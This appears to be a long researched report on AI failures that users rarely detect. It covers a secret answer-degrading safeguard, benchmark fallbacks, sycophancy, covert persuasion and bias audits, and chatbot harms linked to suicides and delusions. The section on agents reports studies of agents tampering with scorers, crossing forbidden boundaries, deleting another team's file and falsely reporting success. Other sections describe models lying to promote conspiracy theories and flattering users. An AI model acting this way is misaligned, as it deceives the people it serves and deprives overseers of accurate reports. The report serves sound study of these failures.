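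Those groups would have struggled to discover the measure. As with Claude Code, a single weak answer isn't enough to show a decline, which can only be detected by comparing many tasks from before and after the change. Fable 5 was new, so there were no earlier results, and the affected users had no unrestricted copy to compare it with. They could at most have noticed that the model was surprisingly poor at one kind of work. The public learned of the measure because Anthropic had described it in a document and a reader found the passage.

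The reaction began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Lambert called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening everyone else's. According to Understanding AI, critics also worried that the secrecy would prevent academics from measuring the model properly.

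Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic reversed the policy. Requests that triggered this safeguard would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking or biology did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list at the front. Readers of the current version can learn that an earlier safeguard modified the model's abilities while it ran, but they depend on people who copied the original wording to see it.

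Anthropic said it had wanted to release the model quickly and safely. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, whereas "invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly". If a competitor sees a notice whenever a request triggers the filter, it can reword the request until the notice disappears and so learn where the filter's limits are. To withstand this, a visible filter also has to block many similar but harmless requests. An invisible filter reveals much less about its limits, so it can allow more harmless requests.

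This is a real advantage, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts the reasoning but argues that the loss of trust outweighs it. Once people know that a company may secretly weaken answers, anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning can suspect sabotage. The commentary suggests that worry over 3% of queries would do far more harm than openly downgrading 0.3% of them.

Hiding a filter also prevents anyone outside the company from discovering its mistakes. Anthropic said the invisible safeguard would produce very few false positives, and this may have been true. But when "What is protein?" triggered the biology filter, a journalist could show it only because a notice appeared. If that filter had silently made the answer worse, the journalist would probably have thought Fable 5 was bad at biology.

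The same commentary also points out that all developers train their models to avoid certain subjects, and that users can't see this either. The comparison is partly fair, since training can make answers worse without anyone noticing. But the Fable 5 measure went further, because Anthropic planned to recognise particular requests and give worse answers that looked like the model's best effort.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the measure in the system card, since it could have kept it secret. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind, but other companies may have used one without announcing it. Users also can't confirm that the hidden safeguard is gone. They can see the new notices, but when no notice appears, they can't tell whether Fable 5 is answering normally or a hidden safeguard is still limiting its answers.

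### The trouble with visible fallbacks

Anthropic disclosed its switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but they still caused difficulties for professional model evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how several groups tried to test Fable 5 in June. When they connected to the model directly, a filtered request produced a refusal, which they could count as a failure or send to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered filtered requests automatically, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

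A model's score could depend heavily on how refusals were counted. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied correct answers to almost 38% of the questions. Yet across all of Vals AI's tests, the same choice moved the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who saw only that score would not have noticed a problem.

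The company Artificial Analysis also found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over halfway through. When the evaluators separated the results, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the filters intervened. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse Opus 4.8 was. In Anthropic's own run of the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of attempts, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

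Both ways of scoring are valid. A customer who wants to know what the product will do should count the switches as part of it, while a researcher studying the model's abilities should exclude them. The notices at least let evaluators calculate both scores, which they could not have done with the original invisible safeguard.

As a separate safety measure, Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, which can help it detect misuse. Because of this requirement, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model. The foundation keeps some puzzles secret so that developers can't train their models on them, and sending them to Fable 5 would have left copies with Anthropic.

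### Updates and withdrawals

A developer can replace the model, the system prompt or a filter at any time, and users may notice only that the chatbot seems different. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its chatbot flatter users, and some of the 2026 changes to Claude Code reached users with little or no announcement. Companies have ordinary reasons for saying little. They make many small changes, most of which don't interest users, and users would soon stop reading long notices about each one. A developer that finds a dangerous gap in a filter may also prefer to close it before describing it.

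Fable 5 changed again soon after its first tests. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The evaluators' scores from early June therefore no longer described the product in use, even though its name and underlying model were the same.

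Developers sometimes remove the old model as well. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, users discuss losing both models around 2 June 2026. One writes that there was "no notice, no nothing". Another recalls emails about plans to retire the cheaper models, but had not expected it so suddenly. A subscriber who had saved an example of a GPT-5.3-Codex failure in May could no longer reproduce it in Codex with that subscription in mid-June.

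Some business customers could still use the same model. GitHub (2026), which sells the programming assistant Copilot, promised to keep GPT-5.3-Codex available to them until 4 February 2027, a year after its launch, so that companies would have enough stability for their security and safety reviews. Outside researchers need the same stability to check a reported failure, but GitHub offers it only on its business and enterprise plans. The instructions and filters around a model can also change while it remains available, so a researcher with access would still need a record of them to repeat an old test exactly.

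## Failures that users do not recognise

Some failures stay hidden even when a developer conceals nothing, because the user reads the whole answer and finds nothing wrong with it. Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before they pay, such as the colour of a coat, from qualities they discover only through use, such as the taste of tinned fish. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after use unless they pay for more information. One of their examples was appendix removal. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so a surgeon who recommends needless operations may get no more complaints than an honest one.

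Chatbot answers fall all along this scale.

| Answer | When the user can judge it | Who could judge it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| A joke or a poem | On reading it | Nobody |
| A recipe or a spreadsheet formula | On trying it | A cook or an accountant |
| A summary of the news | Only by checking other sources | A journalist who covered the story |
| Advice about a quarrel | Perhaps never, because the user can't see how different advice would have turned out | Somebody who has heard both sides |
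| An agent's report that it has finished a job | When something breaks, if it does | Somebody who inspects the work |
| A suggestion that depends on the user's name | Never, from one account | Somebody who compares many accounts |

Whether users can recognise a bad answer depends partly on their expertise. A tax adviser can judge a tax answer that a client has to take on trust. Darby and Karni noted that the line between experience and credence qualities blurs when a quality takes a long time to become apparent. A chatbot's pension advice may prove bad only after 30 years, when the user is unlikely to post about it.

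Exposure by users works well for failures in jokes and recipes. Users have almost no chance of recognising the failures near the bottom of the table, so even a very large audience may produce hardly any complaints about them.

### Plausible errors

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published an audit of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. A fifth had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

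The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and developers have since replaced the models, so the percentages are probably out of date. They also include errors that a reader would not notice. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death, and most people who follow the news would catch that. To catch a sourcing error, the reader has to open the link, find the passage and compare it with the answer, and people often use a chatbot to avoid this work.

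In a 2024 study, Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University measured recognition more directly. They gave ChatGPT 517 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with ones written by people. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, partly because they were thorough and well phrased.

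The sample was only twelve people, and the chatbot is several generations old. But the participants were well placed to notice errors, since they knew how to program, had another answer to compare and were there to evaluate what they read. Most users have none of these advantages, so they probably miss a larger share of such errors.

### Flattery that passes for objectivity

Users can easily spot a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a less obvious kind of sycophancy, in which the chatbot approves of what the user has done. It can do this while contradicting the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "No, you did not" disagrees with them but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

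The researchers asked eleven AI models to judge 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models cleared them 51% of the time on average. A Reddit verdict isn't a moral fact, and the researchers acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms. But if the models were only applying different norms, we would expect them to be harsher than people sometimes. The models were also much more approving than human advisers on general requests for advice. In the version of the paper published in *Science* in 2026, the overall difference is 49%.

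Two experiments tested how this approval affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI response that either took their side or blamed them. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares the ratings from people who received approving answers with the ratings from those who received critical ones.

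| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less willing to repair a relationship. In their written comments, they called the approving chatbot objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they did the critical one. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know that models flatter them. The researchers were surprised that users didn't know the flattery was making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

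In the conversations about real conflicts, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral version, so some of the gap in the table's ratings may come from people's dislike of a chatbot that blamed them. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, and no one established who was at fault, so the approving answer may have been correct for some participants. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because the human verdict in those had gone against the person.

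In the imagined cases, the researchers wrote each response in both a warm, casual style and a more machine-like one, and approval had much the same effect on participants' judgements of the dispute in either style. This matters for exposure because people complained about tone in April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. It was already telling people they were in the right when others thought they weren't, and it had caused no comparable outcry.

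### Persuasion, open and covert

A chatbot could also change people's minds without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some randomly assigned participants used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

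Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that most earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into openly persuasive conversations that a real chatbot can't force on its users.

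The small average shift is reassuring, but it could have several causes. The covert arguments may have been weak, participants may have noticed the slant and discounted it, or the policy may seldom have come up. If, hypothetically, it came up for only one participant in ten, the average of 0.034 would imply a shift of 0.34 among those who heard the arguments, nearly as much as the open conversation produced. A company would still move few people this way on an obscure policy, but it might move more on a subject that users raise every day.

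The effect is also too small for any individual user to find by looking through a chat history. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers can narrow this by adjusting for what people believed beforehand, but without such adjustments they would need about 13,600 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations reliably. Pooling users' transcripts might not reveal the effect either, because this chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its answers would lean in both directions. A company that pushed everybody the same way would be easier to catch.

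*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared spoken conversations with AI models across four groups and found that opinions shifted even when the model had no instructions to persuade. In such cases, there is no secret instruction for a user to extract or an employee to leak.

People's ratings do little to help separate good persuasion from bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model either to argue against the theory or to argue for it, with permission to lie. The model substantially changed average belief in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than the others did, and they reported greater trust in AI.

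One reason users miss failures may be that factual claims persuade people who have no time to check them. *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, from the London School of Economics, describes experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models. Arguments full of facts and evidence changed the most minds, but the more information the models supplied, the less accurate it tended to be.

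Recognising a chatbot's influence seems to protect people from it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, though the researchers had chosen issues on which AI had previously been especially persuasive. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a warning. These findings are a problem for relying on users to expose such failures, because the warning has to come from someone who already knows about them.

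Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, doubts that much AI persuasion is happening. Tadepalli argues that political campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to very persuasive models, so if the laboratory results carried over, the effects should be visible, and they aren't. The argument is fairly strong for open campaigning, because somebody would probably boast of success or leak it, but weaker for covert persuasion, which would leave little to see. The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted their participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. On present evidence, including the eight-week experiment, a large hidden shift in opinion is unlikely, but it is almost impossible for users to rule out small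 ones.

### Agents that report success

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task with tools, for example by editing files or running programs, and then reports back. Many people use agents for work they can't do themselves or don't want to inspect. If the agent takes a forbidden shortcut and reports that it has finished, the user may see only the report. Researchers call a shortcut reward hacking when it satisfies the check on the agent's work without doing what the person wanted.

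On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that the testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

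| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large for any one model. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders is uncertain. But this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

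These figures count cheating, whether or not the agent then lied about it. One of Gray Swan's examples comes close to a false report. An agent told to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person who gave the order would have seen the extra free space they had asked for.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set models hacking exercises with fixed rules and used another AI model to search the records for violations. It published the results in July 2026 as *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A Chinese report on the study, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives cheating rates for five models, from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When the researchers asked the models about their conduct,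 the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules. Either way, a user who asks a model whether it did a task properly could get a false yes.

Reading the model's reasoning was no more dependable. The models often took the forbidden step without writing anything about it, and sometimes they considered whether it was cheating, then went ahead. AISI catches much of this because its staff read the records by hand. Ordinary users rarely have time to do that, and they often can't see the full reasoning.

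Even professionals find these failures hard to recognise. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants a known loophole in each task, so that a program can automatically detect whether the agent used it. This works in a test, but nobody can plant loopholes in all the work users give to agents.

False reports can also mislead people who are choosing between agents. Suppose one agent completes 92 of 100 jobs and admits failing at the other eight. A second agent completes 90, admits six failures and disguises the other four as successes. Its users will see a 94% success rate and may recommend it over the honest agent.

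### Bias across many users

Some unfair answers look reasonable one at a time. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) cites a finding that a GPT model was more likely to recommend the film *Black Panther* to people whose names suggested they were Black, and *Little Women* to people with women's names. Nobody who receives one of these suggestions has reason to complain about it, because the pattern appears only when different users' recommendations are compared.

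Researchers find such patterns by sending a model nearly identical requests that differ in one detail. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published a test of this kind in *Nature*, using several models, including GPT-4. They asked the models to judge defendants in imaginary trials based only on a piece of text the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively.

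These models are old, and nobody should use a chatbot to try a murder case, but the example shows how little a single verdict reveals. Most defendants in both groups would have received the same verdict whichever dialect they wrote in. A user who sees one answer cannot detect the gap in convictions between the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting it from unrelated cases, an observer would need about 800 verdicts from each group. An auditor who can submit the same case twice, changing only the dialect, may need fewer.

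The company is much better placed to find these failures because it holds everyone's conversations. In 2024, OpenAI researchers compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests under different users' names. They found no difference in overall quality, and reported that less than 1% of the differences associated with names reflected a harmful stereotype. Outsiders can repeat a test with invented names, but they can't check the figure against real use.

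Cha argues that personalisation is making outside audits less informative. Many audits use a fresh account with no history, while a real user's chatbot may draw on months of earlier conversations. Two members of the same group may also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and one person may change their mind later. In Cha's example, a user first enjoys recommendations for food from their own culture and later finds them reductive. These are good reasons to involve users in audits, but they apply less to a measurable disadvantage, such as a worse offer or a harsher verdict, which is unfair even if nobody notices it.

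### How ratings can reward hidden failures

Developers often train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. This improves a model when people can tell good answers from bad ones, but it can also teach the model to produce errors that people miss.

Let q be the chance that an answer is correct, and m the chance that a rater fails to notice when it is wrong. If raters approve of every correct answer and of every error they miss, the share of answers they approve of is:

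q + (1 − q)m

Training can raise this figure by raising either q or m. If a model is right 60% of the time and raters miss 40% of its errors, they will approve of 76% of its answers. If the model then becomes more convincing but no more accurate, so that raters miss 65% of its errors, approval rises to 86%. Raising accuracy from 60% to about 77%, with raters still missing 40% of errors, would have the same effect. The company couldn't tell from the ratings alone which had happened. Its customers would be worse off if the model had only become more convincing, because it would make as many errors as before and they would recognise fewer of them.

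In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training can make a language model's wrong answers harder for people to recognise. They trained models with a standard method based on human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages of text. Training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programming problems.

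On the reading questions, the models had learned to invent or selectively choose evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. On the programming problems, they had learned to write faulty code that was harder to read and still passed the tests people were likely to run. The judges had only three to ten minutes, so careful experts might have done better, but many users spend less time than that on an answer.

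Later work has extended the finding from errors to other failures. Cheng and colleagues point out that people gave higher ratings to answers that sided with them, so a developer that trains on ratings will tend to get more flattery, and one that tracks how often people return has little reason to remove it. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 is consistent with this. Costello and colleagues also found that misleading conversations about conspiracy theories received higher ratings.

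Agents usually learn from automatic checks as well as human ratings, and these checks can also miss failures. An agent that cheats to pass a faulty test gets the same reward as one that does the work. Faisal reports that research published by Anthropic in August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Developers can reduce failures that their users would never have reported, provided they measure them some other way. AISI found that more capable models didn't cheat more often and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Gray Swan's results also suggest this. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and cheating rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. In Costello's experiments, telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy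 theories.

### Who notices, and how late

Some of these failures come to light, often through people who never used the chatbot. Invented legal citations are the best-documented example. On 1 March 2023, two New York lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that relied on research from ChatGPT. Several of the cases it cited did not exist. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the cases, and in June the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

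The same thing has happened many times since. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, and it passed 500 entries in autumn 2025. It includes only cases where a court noticed the false material, so the real number of false citations is higher.

Courts are unusually good at finding this kind of error because each side pays somebody to look for mistakes in the other's work, anyone can look up whether a case exists, and judges publish their decisions. Advice about a quarrel gets no such scrutiny. The other person in the quarrel might well object to the chatbot's version of events, but usually doesn't know that the conversation took place.

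An agent's failure comes to light when somebody needs the thing it broke. In the shared-storage example, that would be the team whose file disappeared. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, mostly by programmers, and sorts them with an AI model. Nobody has verified the individual reports. The model classed 622 of them as destructive actions, 217 as reward hacking, 87 as faked measurements and 45 as tampering with tests, and one report can fall into several categories. The gap may mean that agents destroy things more often than they cheat. It may also mean that people notice a missing file sooner than a test an agent has quietly rewritten.

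A smaller collection offers clearer evidence that concealment sometimes fails. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. Because the list includes only cases that people discovered, it can't show how often agents act against users' intentions without being caught.

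Comparing many people's reports can reveal a pattern that none of them saw. Rowe and colleagues, who analysed Reddit posts about harm from AI, suggest that such data can give early warning of problems that other methods take longer to investigate, though they describe the posts as partial and noisy traces. Comparing reports helps most when each person has noticed something, such as a change in a chatbot's personality, without knowing that others have too. It can't reveal that a news summary was false if every reader believed it.

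Correcting false information sometimes works even when it is done late. In Costello's experiments, telling participants afterwards what had been false reversed the effect of the conspiracy arguments. But someone has to know whom to correct. The researchers had a list of participants and a record of every conversation, whereas a company that discovers a misleading answer may have to search its logs for everyone who received it, and most people misled by a chatbot will never receive a correction.

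Discovering flattery in personal advice took a research team and most of a year. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025. They released their results in October, 11 months after the date of the GPT-4o version they had used, and by then OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.

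## Harm in private conversations

Flattering advice about a quarrel may end a friendship. In a small share of conversations, the possible harm is much greater because the user is suicidal or losing touch with reality. The public is especially unlikely to hear about these conversations, because often only the user has read them, and the user may be dead, deluded, ashamed or a child.

### Witnesses who do not publish

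Users can expose a failure only if they recognise it and then post it. When a chatbot deludes users into believing they have made a world-changing discovery, they think the conversation went well and don't recognise the failure. A user who recovers may see what went wrong, but posting the transcript would show strangers, and perhaps an employer, the record of a breakdown. A child may not know that a reply was dangerous, or may fear what a parent would do after reading it.

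The severity of a harm can therefore make users less likely to post about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot irritates 1,000 users and contributes to a mental health crisis in 20. If 10% of the irritated users post about it but only 2% of those in crisis do, the public will see about 100 posts about irritation and probably none about a crisis.

People close to the user may notice nothing either. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, and his father said the family never worried about it, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, and his family alleges that the chatbot had acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their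 Fight* (2026), his father said that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. A parent glancing at the screen could have taken these words for an interest in ancient Greece.

### How cases reached the public

Relatives have often been the first outsiders to read these private conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson PC (2026), his parents' law firm. His father found the conversations while searching Adam's phone for an explanation. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company.

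On 6 November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The other three could describe their own experiences. For three weeks, ChatGPT had convinced one of them, a Canadian named Allan Brooks, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. After he recovered, he gave his transcript to The New York Times.

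Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* summarises the newspaper's analysis of 300 hours of conversation. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages thought the man appeared to be having a manic episode with psychotic features. Reading a transcript is not the same as examining a patient, but few cases have such a complete record or a user so willing to share it.

In the same week of August 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online since May 2023. Its reporters found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims to people who seemed to believe them. If "dozens" means about 50, that is about one conversation in 2,000, but the rate can't be applied to all users, because people don't post conversations they are ashamed of and may be keen to post ones in which they believe they made a great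 discovery.

Some deluded users do post, which gives other people a chance to recognise the failure. In about May 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit community enthusiastic about AI, announced that they had banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes the moderators, who blamed chatbots for feeding unstable people's egos. They were not clinicians and they wrote about these users with contempt, but as AI enthusiasts they had little reason to exaggerate its harms. Until the announcement they had been banning people quietly, which also removed evidence of the failures.

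Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025 he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that the chatbot confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The Wall Street Journal could describe the conversations within weeks because he had published some of them, but nobody had acted on the videos in time.

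| Case | When the harm happened | How it reached the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | April 2025 | His parents read the conversations and sued in August 2025 | Four and a half months |
| Allan Brooks | May 2025 | He recovered and gave a newspaper his transcript, which it analysed in August 2025 | Over two months |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams | August 2025 | Reporters used videos he had posted | About three weeks |
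| Mathias Habib | April 2026 | His family sued in October 2026 | Nearly six months |

These delays cover only cases that became public, so they underestimate how long such harm usually stays hidden. In many other cases, relatives may never have unlocked the phone, or may have read the conversations and told nobody. Mathias Habib's family is the first from the Middle East in its group of lawsuits. That could mean ChatGPT harms fewer people there, but families far from California are also less likely to find a lawyer who will sue in San Francisco.

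The company can also see signs of harm in private conversations. On 10 February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims filed seven suits on 29 April, and Michigan Public (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the authorities. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly the week before the suits.

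Later suits allege that public relations officials overrode a recommendation from OpenAI's safety team to refer the account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this. The company's messages from that time would show who is right.

### What the Raine transcript can prove

OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025, arguing that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

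This is an interpretive denial, because OpenAI accepts that the conversations took place but disputes their effect. Both sides could be quoting accurately. A chatbot that has recommended a helpline 100 times can still write something dangerous the next time. Even a dangerous reply would not prove that Adam would have lived without it. Readers could judge the quotations better if they had the full transcripts, but OpenAI said it had filed the transcripts under seal because they were so sensitive.

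A Superior Court of California order of 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), joined the case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge took charge. OpenAI had supported the request to join them, and Adam's father had opposed it. Joining the cases avoids contradictory rulings and means the families don't each have to gather the same evidence. But during the pause, nobody could ask the court to force OpenAI to hand over documents.

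Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers on 4 August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, and the two sides still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI maintains, the stricter rules on defective products would not apply. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, there was still no verdict on the claims both sides had made publicly about the transcript.

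The Connecticut deaths have led to lawsuits in two courts. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's killing, and the federal case concerns Soelberg's suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state court considered the other.

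### How many people are affected?

Lawsuits can't show how common such conversations are, because a suit requires serious harm, a surviving record, somebody willing to make it public and a lawyer who thinks the case can succeed. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published its own estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

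| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

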